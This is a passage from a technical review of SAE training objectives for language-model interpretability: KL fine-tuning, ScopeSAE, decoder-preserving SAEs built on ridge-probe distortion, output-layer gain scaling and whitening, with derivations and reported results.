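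The strongest evidence that the error is simple comes from restricting the fine-tuning. Karvonen replaced the full update of the SAE's weights with a low-rank one, and a rank-2 update captured more than half of the improvement. For an SAE with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the decoder has about 150 million entries, while a rank-2 change to it has about 136,000 adjustable numbers. That change can move each latent's direction only by a mixture of the same two vectors, so more than half of the gain from fine-tuning doesn't require a substantially new dictionary.

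A result from Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. One layer probably could not have repaired so much if the reconstructions had disrupted many separate computations deep in the model.

It is less clear what the error consists of. With the latents fixed, finding the best decoder under MSE is a linear regression, and the regression for each direction of activation space is independent of the others. The solution has the lowest possible average squared error in every direction at once. It therefore also minimises the average of e'Me for every M that stays the same from token to token, and no linear map after the decoder can reduce that average. This is a problem for the guess that MSE gives some directions the wrong weight and that the corrections trade accuracy in less sensitive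 directions for accuracy in more sensitive ones.

Karvonen's linear map did help, so either the SAE's training hadn't converged or the map helped in a way that a constant M can't describe. For example, the model may be sensitive to different directions on different tokens, or errors at several positions may combine. Reweighting the loss with an averaged sensitivity matrix would not give the decoder such gains, but it could still help by changing the encoder and therefore the information that the latents carry.

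The encoder also limits what the corrections can achieve. A map after the SAE receives only the reconstruction, so it can't restore a feature if the active latents carry no information about it. Once one correction makes the best use of the available information, adding another of the same kind helps little. Reducing the remaining loss increase requires different latents or more of them.

### Matching the model or predicting the text

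The loss increase and the KL divergence usually rise and fall together, but they are averages over different tokens. If the next token is t, the loss increase on that token is log p(t) − log q(t). Averaging this over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution p gives the KL divergence from p to q, which is never negative. The reported loss increase is the average over real text, so it is negative when q predicts that text better than p does.

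Suppose the model gives one of two possible next tokens a probability of 0.6, and the SAE's reconstruction raises this to 0.9. If that token comes next, the loss falls by 0.41. If the other token comes next, the loss rises by 1.39. If the favoured token appears 60% of the time, the loss rises by 0.31 on average, which equals the KL divergence. But if the model was underconfident and the token appears 90% of the time, the loss falls by 0.23 on average. The KL divergence is still 0.31, because it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

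*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) reports an example on real models, an SAE whose reconstructions lowered the language model's loss below that of the unmodified model. The method uses gradients only to choose the training data. For each token, it uses attribution to estimate how much the activation at each candidate layer contributes to the log-probability of the next token, standardises these scores across layers, and selects the layer with the highest score. A single TopK SAE then learns to reconstruct the selected activations from all layers. Its loss is ordinary normalised MSE, with no KL term and no extra weight on sensitive directions.

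On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active latents, the SAE had these results:

| SAE | Change in loss | KL divergence | NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK at layer 11 | +0.10 | 109 | 0.13 |
| ScopeSAE | −0.20 | 495 | 0.24 |
| ScopeSAE, decoder fine-tuned with KL | +0.07 | 98 | not reported |

The KL values seem to be totals over texts of 512 tokens, which would make them about 0.21, 0.97 and 0.19 per token. ScopeSAE is the best of the three by the usual measure of fidelity, and its reconstruction seems to improve on the original by that measure, but it changes the model's predictions about five times as much as the other two, as measured by KL divergence.

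The next token helps to choose the layer. Zeng and colleagues got almost the same result when they used the model's own most likely token instead, which ruled out leakage of the next token into the reconstruction as the main cause. They then split the text by whether the model's top prediction was correct. The loss fell by 0.44 where it was correct and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. ScopeSAE apparently makes the model more confident in what it already predicts, as in the two-token example.

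Zeng and colleagues regard the higher KL divergence as a natural result of sharper predictions rather than a defect. This is hard to accept for a tool that is supposed to explain the model, because if an SAE makes the model's uncertain predictions sharper, its latents describe a different predictor. The lower loss also shows that the original model's probabilities didn't match the text very well, since any change to a perfectly calibrated model's predictions would raise the average loss. Imperfect calibration would not be surprising, because all the models they tested were tuned to follow instructions, while the test data was ordinary web text.

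In the fine-tuned version, Zeng and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder on a mixture of MSE and KL divergence. The same latents were active on the same tokens, but the predictions were much closer to the original ones and the improvement in loss disappeared. This shows how little the sign of the loss change depends on the latents. Zeng and colleagues take the result as evidence that their selection of activations had given the decoder a special structure. It equally shows that a decoder can turn one set of latents into either a faithful copy of the model or a sharper version of it.

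Another of their experiments is relevant to the gradient penalties in the previous section. They split ScopeSAE's reconstruction error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction separately. The part along the gradient was about 1% as long as the whole error, but restoring it lowered the loss by 0.11, while restoring the perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33. A first-order estimate gives the perpendicular part no effect, so a penalty on |g·e| would not have captured the larger of the two changes. Training through the model on KL divergence takes it into account.

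### Transcoders and public collections

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) also applied Karvonen's KL fine-tuning method to transcoders for a small language model, and reports that the fine-tuning can improve performance when a transcoder replaces part of the model.

With a transcoder at every layer, original and replacement layers can be combined in many ways, and a dictionary that works in one combination may fail in another. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) addresses this by adding "bridging" terms to the training loss, alongside the KL divergence at the output and a normalised squared error at each layer. One bridging term passes the activations produced by the transcoders through the remaining layers of the target model, and another passes the target model's activations through the remaining transcoder layers. Both penalise the KL divergence from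 the target model's output. This makes it harder for the transcoders to learn to produce the right output through activations that only they can use, because the original layers must be able to continue from the reconstructed activations, and the replacement layers from the original ones.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) gives evidence that such mismatches matter. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the paper compares its main method, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations, with transcoders trained end to end. A transcoder can receive either the model's original activations or ones that earlier transcoders have already altered. The weight-based method was more robust than the end-to-end methods when evaluation conditions differed from training conditions. A dictionary trained through the rest of a model therefore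 adapts partly to the set-up in which it was trained.

The largest public release to use a KL term is *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google's collection for the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues trained its SAEs on MSE and then fine-tuned "a select few" SAEs and transcoders with a version of Karvonen's combined loss. They hoped this would produce latents that matter more for the model's predictions, but they published no separate evaluation of the fine-tuned versions.

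## Can an SAE be trained to preserve what linear probes can read?

End-to-end training preserves the computation that a language model performs on an activation. Researchers also read activations directly, often with a linear probe, which predicts a property of the text, such as its language, from a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. An SAE can lose information that these probes use.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. Probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 even on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that were not in their training data. Probes trained on SAE reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower on new prompts of the kinds in their training data, but 0.048 lower on the new datasets and jailbreaks.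 Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the 0.048 gap to 0.039.

The decoder-preserving SAE (DPSAE), from July 2026, adds a loss term intended to preserve information that linear probes can read. "Decoder" here means a probe, not the SAE's own decoder. In its basic form, the term needs no labels and doesn't require running the model's later layers. It compares the best probe for the original activations with the best probe for the reconstructions, across many possible properties at once.

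### One matrix for every probe

Take a group of n tokens and write their activations as the rows of a matrix X. A target y lists the number that a probe should predict for each token, for example 1 if the text is in French and 0 if it isn't. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + τ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and the constant τ sets how strongly. The solution has a closed form, and the predictions of the best probe are

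Xw = K_X y, with K_X = X(X'X + τI)⁻¹X'

The matrix K_X has one row and one column per token. It depends on the activations and τ but not on the target, so multiplying any target by K_X gives the predictions of the best probe for that target, without fitting the probe separately.

The reconstructions X̂ have their own matrix, K_X̂. For a target y, the predictions of the two best probes differ by (K_X − K_X̂)y. The distortion is the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the matrices:

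D² = ‖K_X − K_X̂‖²

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, proved that this equals the average squared difference between the two probes' predictions when the targets are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They used the result to explain existing ways of comparing neural networks. Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *GULP*, had already built a distance between networks from ridge probes. Both works compare representations that already exist, whereas the DPSAE uses the comparison to train a new one. Its loss is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

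reconstruction error + γ D²/‖K_X‖²

where γ sets the weight of the distortion. Dividing by ‖K_X‖² makes the distortion relative to the size of the original predictions.

Training estimates the distortion from 16 random targets at a time. For each target, it compares the predictions from the original activations with those from the reconstructions. The resulting gradient is so noisy that training has to average out the noise over many steps. The average gradient over 256 such sets of targets still differed from the exact gradient by about 14%. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of sets, so the noise in the gradient from a single set must be about twice as large as the exact gradient.

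The method needs the weight penalty. The GPT-2 experiments use groups of 128 tokens, and each activation has 768 dimensions. With so few tokens, a probe without a penalty could fit almost any target perfectly from either the original activations or a mediocre reconstruction. Both matrices would then be close to the identity, and the distortion would be close to zero regardless of the SAE's quality. The experiments avoid this by setting τ so that the diagonal entries of K_X average 0.25.

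### Equal errors, different probes

A case with two tokens and two dimensions shows why MSE and sparsity don't determine which probes still work after SAE reconstruction. The first token has the activation (1, 0) and the second has (0, 1). One probe is trained to detect a property that only the first token has, and another to detect a property that only the second has. With τ = 1, each probe predicts 0.5 for the token that has its property, because the weight penalty lowers the prediction from the correct value of 1.

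Now compare two reconstructions, P and Q. Each shrinks one of the activations to half its length and copies the other exactly:

| | Activations | Squared error | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | (0.5, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q | (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

P and Q have the same squared error, and an SAE could produce either with one active latent per token. But P preserves only what the second probe reads, and Q preserves only what the first probe reads.

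No information is lost in either case. A probe fitted to P could restore the first prediction to 0.5 by doubling its weight, but the penalty keeps the weight from growing that much. So the distortion measures how easily a probe can read information, and an SAE can score badly just by making part of the activation too small.

The total distortion is also the same for P and Q, at 0.09. If every target counts equally, the new loss, like MSE, doesn't distinguish between them. Preferring P or Q requires a reason to care more about one property than the other.

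### Equal weights keep the old order

The effect of the distortion term is easiest to calculate for a simpler compression that limits the reconstruction to a fixed number of directions but doesn't require sparsity. Under MSE, the best choice is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. Dropping a direction adds s to the squared error, where s is the sum of the activations' squared components along that direction over all tokens.

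Dropping the same direction adds

(s/(s + τ))²

to the distortion. This also grows with s, so the distortion ranks directions in exactly the same order as PCA. Only the costs change. The squared error has no upper limit, but the distortion from dropping one direction can never exceed 1.

The features A and B from earlier have sizes 10 and 1. If each is active on one token in the group, their values of s are 100 and 1. The table adds a third, weaker feature, again with τ = 1:

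| | s | Squared error if dropped | Distortion if dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 100 | 100 | 0.98 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Weak feature | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Dropping A increases MSE 100 times as much as dropping B does, but increases the distortion only about four times as much. An SAE with room for only one of them would still keep A, even though B matters far more to the model's output, because the distortion does not depend on the features' effects on the logits.

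The upper limit could help with the massive activations that Delisle and Tan studied, where one direction contains most of the variance. Dropping such a direction adds at most 1 to the distortion, and so does dropping any other direction that is large compared with τ. Very weak directions fare worse, however. The weak feature in the table counts about 2,500 times less than B under the distortion, compared with 100 times less under MSE. Equal weighting therefore raises the relative importance of middling directions, but not of the smallest ones.

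An SAE has more freedom than this calculation allows, because it can use different directions for different tokens. One experiment tested the effect of this freedom on artificial sparse data with more features than dimensions. With all targets weighted equally, DPSAEs had lower distortion than SAEs trained on MSE for all ten random seeds, by a median of 15.5%, but their NMSE was 12.4% higher. The two losses therefore led to different solutions in this sparse setting, but preserving the probes better meant reconstructing less accurately.

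### Choosing which probes to protect

Before training, a researcher can declare a task prior, which is a distribution over targets. It changes the ranking by giving some targets more weight than others. The distortion is then the average disagreement between probes over that distribution. For example, a researcher who wants to monitor a model for deception could give targets related to honesty more weight than targets related to punctuation.

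Each direction of activation space has a pattern across the tokens: strong on some, weak or absent on others. In the simplest case, the prior gives each of these patterns its own weight ω, with no interactions between them. Dropping a direction then adds

ω (s/(s + τ))²

to the distortion. Let A's pattern have a weight of 1. Dropping A costs 0.98 and dropping B costs 0.25ω, so the distortion favours keeping B once B's weight exceeds

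0.98/0.25 ≈ 3.9

This is a modest preference, given that dropping B adds only a hundredth as much squared error as dropping A. But the full loss also contains MSE, which still favours A. If the loss is the squared error plus ten times the distortion, dropping A adds 109.8 to the loss and dropping B adds 1 + 2.5ω, so the SAE keeps A until B's weight ω reaches about 43.5. As with the sensitivity matrices described earlier, a prior that looks strong may still be too weak to change which feature the SAE learns.

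A second experiment on artificial data tested a declared prior over a family of tasks in a real sparse bottleneck. The evaluation used new combinations of those tasks, so the SAE couldn't succeed by protecting only the exact training targets. Over ten seeds, distortion on the protected tasks fell from 0.1755 with MSE training to 0.1332 with the prior, a 24% reduction.

To check the crossover formula, the experiment varied the relative weight of the protected tasks from a quarter of the predicted threshold to four times it. If the formula applied, the benefit should have jumped somewhere in this range, but the median reduction stayed between 23.9% and 26.6%, with no jump or steady rise. The benefit is therefore not sensitive to the exact weight, but the formula doesn't predict when it appears. The formula assumes that the directions are perpendicular and that the same set applies to all tokens,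 and neither assumption holds for an SAE with overlapping latents.

The tasks and data were artificial, so the experiment shows that a prior can work when the researcher knows the relevant family of targets. For a language model, someone would have to specify that family from real properties of text. A narrow prior also brings back the problem of directions with no weight, because the distortion term does not protect targets that the prior leaves out.

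### Rotations that leave every probe intact

The reconstruction error has to stay in the loss because zero distortion doesn't require an accurate reconstruction. K_X depends on the activations only through the dot products between tokens, and rotating or reflecting all the activations together leaves these unchanged. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that their distance between representations is zero exactly when one is a rotation or reflection of the other.

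The rotation doesn't hurt a probe fitted afterwards, because the probe's weights can rotate too, but the later layers of a frozen language model have fixed weights. Suppose a reconstruction swaps the directions of A and B. After refitting, every ridge probe works as well as before, so the distortion is zero. But the model's later layers now process A as B. On a token where A has its usual size of 10, A shifts the logit by 20 instead of 0.1.

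MSE rules this out by tying each reconstruction to the original coordinates. As long as τ is fixed and the activations have limited size, a small enough squared error guarantees a small distortion, but the converse does not hold. An SAE that reconstructed perfectly would preserve every probe's output without any extra term. The distortion term can make a difference only because a sparse reconstruction leaves some error, which can be distributed in many ways.

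Rotations also explain why making properties easier to read from the reconstruction doesn't necessarily improve the latents. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes this argument for a linear autoencoder with perpendicular decoder directions. Rotating the decoder directions among themselves, and the latents to match, leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A probe that can use all the latents performs just as well afterward, but a probe limited to a few can get worse, because a property that one latent represented may now be spread over several. Sparsity restricts such rotations in a real SAE, but the distortion term doesn't prevent them, because it depends only on the reconstructions. In one test on Pythia-160M, probes limited to five latents did not improve with a DPSAE.

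### Results on GPT-2 small

The main language-model test used activations from GPT-2 small, taken after the eighth of its 12 layers, and weighted all targets equally. The SAEs had 16,384 latents and used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch, here at 32 per token. The test consisted of three pairs of runs, each on 100 million tokens. Within a pair, the DPSAE and the standard SAE started from the same weights and were trained on the same tokens in the same order, which removes much of the random variation between runs.

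On new text, the DPSAEs had 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8% less distortion than their partners, with practically the same NMSE and sparsity. The lower distortion is expected, since the DPSAEs were trained to reduce it, but the lack of any real increase in reconstruction error is more informative. Evidently, SAEs with the same NMSE and L0 can preserve different amounts of what probes can read, and training on MSE alone preserves less than is possible.

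The distortion depends on choices such as the number of tokens in a group, so its size has no absolute meaning. The DPSAEs kept their advantage in all three pairs when the evaluation used groups of 64 or 256 tokens, stronger or weaker weight penalties, or shuffled tokens instead of consecutive ones. In single pairs of runs, the distortion fell by over 10% after the fourth layer of GPT-2 small and by 9.1% after the eighth layer of a Pythia model. These results are encouraging, but one pair per setting is little evidence of how much the result varies between models.

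A simpler alternative is a loss that uses a fixed matrix M, computed once from the covariance of the activations, to give each direction the penalty from the PCA calculation above. Training SAEs with this matrix changed the distortion by less than 1% and raised NMSE by about 0.9%. DPSAEs with a larger γ than in the main test reduced distortion by 24% but raised NMSE by about 7%. Another control, which rescaled all directions to have equal variance, increased distortion by about 12%.

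These comparisons favour the DPSAE, but they weren't fair because the methods had different reconstruction errors. A later attempt to match the errors failed because none of the five weights tried for the fixed matrix gave an NMSE in the intended range. It is therefore still unclear whether the DPSAE needs to compare probes at every step or whether a fixed weighting of the error could work as well.

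### An average gain with losers

The reduction of about 11% is an average over targets. An SAE with a lower total than another may still work less well for some probes, as in the example with P and Q.

To see how the gain was distributed, the evaluation compared the two SAEs of each pair on 4,096 random targets in every group of tokens. A difference counted only if it exceeded 5% of the standard SAE's average error in that group. The DPSAE did better in a little over two thirds of the comparisons and the standard SAE in 9–10%, while the remaining 22–23% were too close to count. A researcher interested in one particular property could therefore be worse off with the DPSAE.

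The three pairs showed hardly more agreement about which targets gained than chance would predict. About 32.7% of the comparisons favoured the DPSAE in all three pairs, compared with the 31.8% expected if the runs had been completely independent. The size of each target's gain was also only weakly correlated between runs, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.08. So there is little sign that the new loss makes SAEs recover a consistent set of properties that MSE neglects. It seems to produce small improvements across many targets, in a pattern that depends on the random seed.

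Random targets are also a poor stand-in for the properties people want to read. A random target assigns an arbitrary number to each of 128 tokens, and almost none of these patterns corresponds to a real property such as a language, a topic or a harmful request, yet equal weighting treats them all as equally important. Real properties might gain more or less than the average. The natural way to find out would be to use a task prior built from real properties, which the GPT-2 experiments did not include.

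### Refitted probes and fixed ones

The distortion compares two probes, one fitted to the original activations and the other to the reconstructions. It doesn't directly measure how a probe trained on the original activations performs when applied unchanged to the reconstructions. If that probe has weights w, a reconstruction error e changes its prediction by w·e. Penalising the square of this change gives e'Me with M = ww', a sensitivity-weighted loss of the kind described earlier. The language model's later layers are like this fixed probe because they also process the reconstructions without being refitted.

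End-to-end training protects only what the model needs for its output, while a DPSAE is trained to keep information available to any linear probe, including information the model never uses. That could help researchers looking for properties the model represents but doesn't act on. The two aims partly coincided on GPT-2 small, where DPSAEs matched or slightly beat standard SAEs at preserving the model's output on ordinary text but did worse on a task that requires choosing the right name.

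Harvey and colleagues describe the usual argument that information a linear probe can read from a layer may indicate what the layer contributes to the rest of the system, because the next layer can easily read it too. They present this as an imperfect proxy, and the next layer may not read all the information it could.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, give evidence of how much such comparisons can miss. They trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, adding to some a loss that pushed individual neurons to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. CKA, a similarity measure that Harvey and colleagues interpret as agreement between linear readouts, was 0.976 both with and without the extra loss. But a measure of how the neurons were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502 with the extra loss, and the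 specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred images, at 28% compared with 32%. Two sets of activations can thus support nearly the same readouts while their individual units do quite different things, and the same could be true of two SAEs with equally low distortion.

The distortion also tests probes only on the tokens used to fit them. K_X y gives the best probe's predictions for the same tokens that supplied the target, so a low distortion doesn't ensure that the probe will generalise equally well to other text. Smith and colleagues found that replacing activations with reconstructions lowered a probe's performance by less than 0.001 on its training prompts, and that almost all of the damage appeared on unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. To show that a DPSAE reduces this damage, researchers would have to fit probes on one kind of prompt and test them on another.

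## Should the scaling of the model's own output layer be kept or removed?

A language model's output layer multiplies the last activation by a fixed matrix to get the logits. This matrix stretches some directions much more than others. An SAE placed at this point can learn to reconstruct either the activation or the logits. Squared error in the logits includes the stretching, so it is the simplest kind of sensitivity-weighted loss, because the matrix M is the same for every token and is exact even for large errors. Xiao and Wilson tested whether this weighting helps an SAE find the right features, and in their experiments it could help or hurt, depending on how the features were arranged.

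### Removing the gains

Let h be the last activation, μ its average, and W the output matrix after subtracting the mean logit. The singular value decomposition splits W into three steps:

W = UΣV'

V' rotates the activation into new coordinates. Σ multiplies each coordinate by its own constant, called a gain, and U turns the result into logits without changing any lengths. Leaving out Σ gives the unscaled coordinates

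q = V'(h − μ)

which Xiao and Wilson call "readout-canonicalized decision space". Apart from a fixed offset, the logits are UΣq. Multiplying or dividing by the gains converts one description into the other, so both contain the same information about the model's next prediction. Directions with practically no gain are the exception, and Xiao and Wilson leave them out of both.

The two descriptions differ in how they count an error e:

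unscaled error = e₁² + e₂² + …

logit error = σ₁²e₁² + σ₂²e₂² + …

where σ₁, σ₂, … are the gains. The ratio of the largest gain to the smallest is the condition number. It is 100 in the earlier example where equal errors count 10,000 to 1.

For the three language models in the study, the full output matrix responds to every direction of the activation, so V' is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and preserves lengths. Removing the gains therefore gives the ordinary activation in rotated coordinates, and the loss is plain MSE. Keeping the gains gives squared logit error.

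### Features before and after the scaling

To measure whether an SAE finds the right features, Xiao and Wilson made artificial data from 16 known features with random directions in eight dimensions, with two features active at a time. They paired each feature with a different learned direction, chose the pairing with the best overall match, and averaged the cosine similarities.

When all the features had length 1 in the unscaled space, training on the logits recovered the features less well as the gains became more unequal. Recovery was 0.913 with equal gains, 0.744 at a condition number of 10 and 0.506 at 100. Training on the unscaled coordinates gave 0.913 every time, because removing the gains always returned the same data. Adding noise before the scaling left the gap between the two methods at a condition number of 100 almost unchanged.

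The scores need a baseline because the matching picks the best pairs even among unrelated directions. Two sets of 16 random directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.5, by a rough estimate. The SAE trained on logits may therefore have recovered almost nothing at a condition number of 100.

A further experiment kept the condition number at 100 and changed where the features had length 1:

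| Features have length 1 in | Trained on logits | Trained on unscaled coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| The unscaled space | 0.503 | 0.836 |
| The logits | 0.836 | 0.482 |

The two high scores are identical because the SAE receives the same data in both cases. The informative result is that the score drops to around 0.5 whenever the SAE is trained in the wrong coordinates. Neither keeping nor removing the scaling is better in general, and the condition number alone isn't enough to predict which will work.

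Scaling can make distinct features nearly parallel. For example, gains of 100 and 1 turn two perpendicular features with unscaled directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) into (60, 0.8) and (80, −0.6), which are only 1.2 degrees apart. A single latent along the first axis can then reconstruct either feature with an error of less than 0.02% of its squared length, so learning a second latent would barely reduce the squared error. In the unscaled space, the same latent would miss 64% of one feature's squared length and 36% of the other's. Conversely, if the features are perpendicular in the logits, dividing by the gains puts them on almost the same line.

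A linear map changes the features' lengths and the angles between them but not how many are active, so the features are equally sparse in both spaces. A weighted loss is therefore likely to help recover features only if its weights match a geometry in which the features have similar lengths and clearly different directions. The model's sensitivity may or may not provide that geometry.

### Changing the loss or changing the coordinates

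Even the right weights may not be enough if only the loss uses them. Xiao and Wilson tested this with features of length 1 in the unscaled space and a condition number of 100:

| Encoder receives | Error measured in | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled data | Scaled units | 0.484 |
| Scaled data | Unscaled units | 0.628 |
| Unscaled data | Unscaled units | 0.818 |

The middle row shows the general loss e'Me with a perfectly chosen M, which was possible because the experimenters knew the space in which the features were made. It closed 43% of the gap between the other two rows, and 35% in a separate run with more data and longer training.

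To confirm that the coordinates explained the rest, Xiao and Wilson added a wrapper to the SAE that divides the data by the gains before the encoder, multiplies the output by them after the decoder, and measures the error in unscaled units. This reproduced training on unscaled data to within rounding error.

The encoder is the likely obstacle when only the loss changes. In the example above, the two features differ mainly in their second coordinate, which after scaling is about a hundredth as large as the first. To tell them apart, the encoder needs weights on that coordinate roughly 100 times as large as before. Such an encoder exists, because an encoder and decoder can absorb any invertible change of coordinates without changing any latent's activation (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*). But training may not find those weights in the time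 available.

Results in *The information geometry of large language models* also suggest that the path of training matters. That work rescaled only the decoder's updates in a TopK SAE, to account for latents that tend to be active together, and left the data and loss unchanged. Across three seeds, the average cosine similarity to planted features rose from 0.167 to 0.480. The share of latents that were ever active also rose, from 22% to 62%, so part of the improvement may come from having more latents in use.

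On real networks, reweighting the loss alone did little or made things worse. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, it raised the explained variance of the unscaled activation from 0.7882 to 0.7886, while changing the coordinates as well raised it to 0.7928. Xiao and Wilson also tried it on networks trained to play Goofspiel, a bidding card game. The explained variance of the logits was 0.77 with ordinary logit training, 0.86 with unscaled coordinates, and 0.24 when the SAE was trained on scaled data with an unscaled loss. In this game the scaling changes from turn to turn with the allowed moves, which probably made the encoder's task harder.

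This is a problem for most of the sensitivity-weighted losses in earlier sections, which change the loss but not the encoder's input. Even if their weights matched the geometry of the features, they might deliver only part of the possible improvement. Giving the encoder matching coordinates is easy with one fixed matrix, but much harder when every token has its own M.

### Reconstruction in language models

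For real language models, Xiao and Wilson measured reconstruction instead. They trained SAEs on the last activations of three small models, using three collections of texts and either 8 or 32 active latents, for 18 settings in total. They scored every SAE by explained variance in both the unscaled space and the logits. The table averages the six settings for each model.

| Model | Condition number | Unscaled space: removing vs keeping gains | Logits: removing vs keeping gains | Unscaled space: removing gains vs ordinary activations |
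|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.4 | +0.009 | −0.003 | +0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.6 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 79.4 | +0.057 | −0.027 | +0.002 |

Removing the gains improved reconstruction in the unscaled space in all 18 settings but worsened reconstruction of the logits in 17. As expected, the SAEs mostly did better on the error they were trained on. The effect was largest for the model with the most unequal gains, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

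The last column is a check on how much the other differences mean. The unscaled coordinates are a rotation of the ordinary activations, so an SAE for one can be converted into an equally good SAE for the other. The small advantage of the unscaled coordinates must therefore come from training, probably because Adam, the optimisation method, adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate and so can behave differently after a rotation. For Qwen3, this advantage is nearly as large as the apparent benefit of removing the gains. In two of Qwen3's six settings, SAEs trained on the ordinary activations reconstructed those activations slightly less well than SAEs trained on the logits did.

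Results from the game-playing networks more strongly suggest that training matters. Removing the gains improved the average reconstruction of the logits from 0.880 to 0.914 in a bargaining game and from 0.765 to 0.864 in Goofspiel. The SAEs trained on logit error therefore reconstructed the logits worse than those trained without the gains, which would not happen if both kinds had reached their best solutions.

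Longer training can shrink such gaps. When Xiao and Wilson restricted Qwen2.5's output to six emotion words, the advantage of unscaled coordinates in reconstructing the logits fell from 0.0198 after 60 passes through the data to 0.0016 after 1,000. But the six-word output layer has a condition number of only 1.4, so there was little scaling to remove. The result doesn't show whether longer training would also shrink the gaps for the full vocabulary, where the SAEs trained for a fixed number of steps.

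These SAEs were also unusual. Each had 1,024 latents, about as many as the activation has dimensions, and was trained for about 320 epochs on one activation from each of 2,400 texts. Xiao and Wilson designed the study to test label detection. Reconstruction was a secondary outcome, which they decided to emphasise after seeing the results.

### Whitening

Whitening also changes the coordinates, but it uses the variation in the data instead of the model's weights. It subtracts the mean activation, rotates the result onto its principal components, and divides each component by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, whether or not the model responds to it. In these units, dropping feature A from the earlier example adds as much reconstruction error as dropping feature B, whereas dropping A adds more error under plain MSE and dropping B adds more under logit error.

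Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and evaluated it with SAEBench. The last two rows below show how well removing a few latents erases an unwanted cue, such as gender in a profession classifier, and how little removing the latents for one class affects other classes.

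| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing an unwanted cue | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Affecting only one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The unrecovered part of the loss more than doubled for ReLU SAEs, from 2.0% to 4.6%, and more than tripled for TopK SAEs, so the drop in fidelity is not small in relative terms, though Sarawatula and Klindt describe it as minor. The gain in probing looks solid, since it is about the same for both types. The measures in the last two rows improved greatly for ReLU SAEs, but these still scored below ordinary TopK SAEs, for which neither measure changed significantly. The ReLU gains may also partly reflect a change in sparsity,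 because the ReLU pairs shared a sparsity penalty, which has a different effect in whitened units, while the TopK pairs had the same number of active latents.

These SAEs have the combination missing from Xiao and Wilson's control. Sarawatula and Klindt gave the encoder whitened data but converted the output back before measuring the error, so the reconstruction loss was still ordinary MSE. The gain in probing must therefore come from the encoder's coordinates and their effect on training, together with the change in the sparsity penalty for the ReLU SAEs, and not from reweighting the reconstruction error.

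One possible mechanism is competition between latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that when a few directions contain most of the variance, most latents never rank among the top k and so stay dead. Whitening fixed this. A large mean activation also causes dead latents, and subtracting it was enough to revive most latents in the worst affected models, which were mainly models of proteins and genomes. But they could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tested, so this mechanism may explain little of the improvement on Pythia and Gemma.

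Whitening did badly in Xiao and Wilson's language-model comparison, where they measured the error in whitened units too. In the unscaled space, explained variance was 0.30 to 0.54 lower than with the gains removed. With 8 or 32 active latents, an SAE can't cover hundreds of directions that all count equally, and many of those directions may be mostly noise. The small training set may have made this worse.

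On artificial data the order was reversed. Whitened SAEs activated the correct features better than SAEs with only the gains removed in 34 of 36 comparisons. This is probably because the artificial features pointed in random directions and so varied about equally in every direction before the scaling. Whitening can undo almost any linear distortion of features spread this evenly, even if the distortion is unknown, but real features may not be spread so evenly.

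The strength of whitening also depends on a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. Delisle and Tan set this constant to one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In a model where one direction contains 99.9% of the total variance, the constant is far larger than the average variance of the remaining thousands of directions. Whitening then mainly shrinks the dominant direction and leaves the relative sizes of the others mostly unchanged.

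### Choosing a geometry without known features

The synthetic experiments would settle the choice for a real model if we knew the space in which its features have similar lengths and clearly different directions. Training a language model doesn't determine that space, because the model's predictions are compatible with many coordinate systems.

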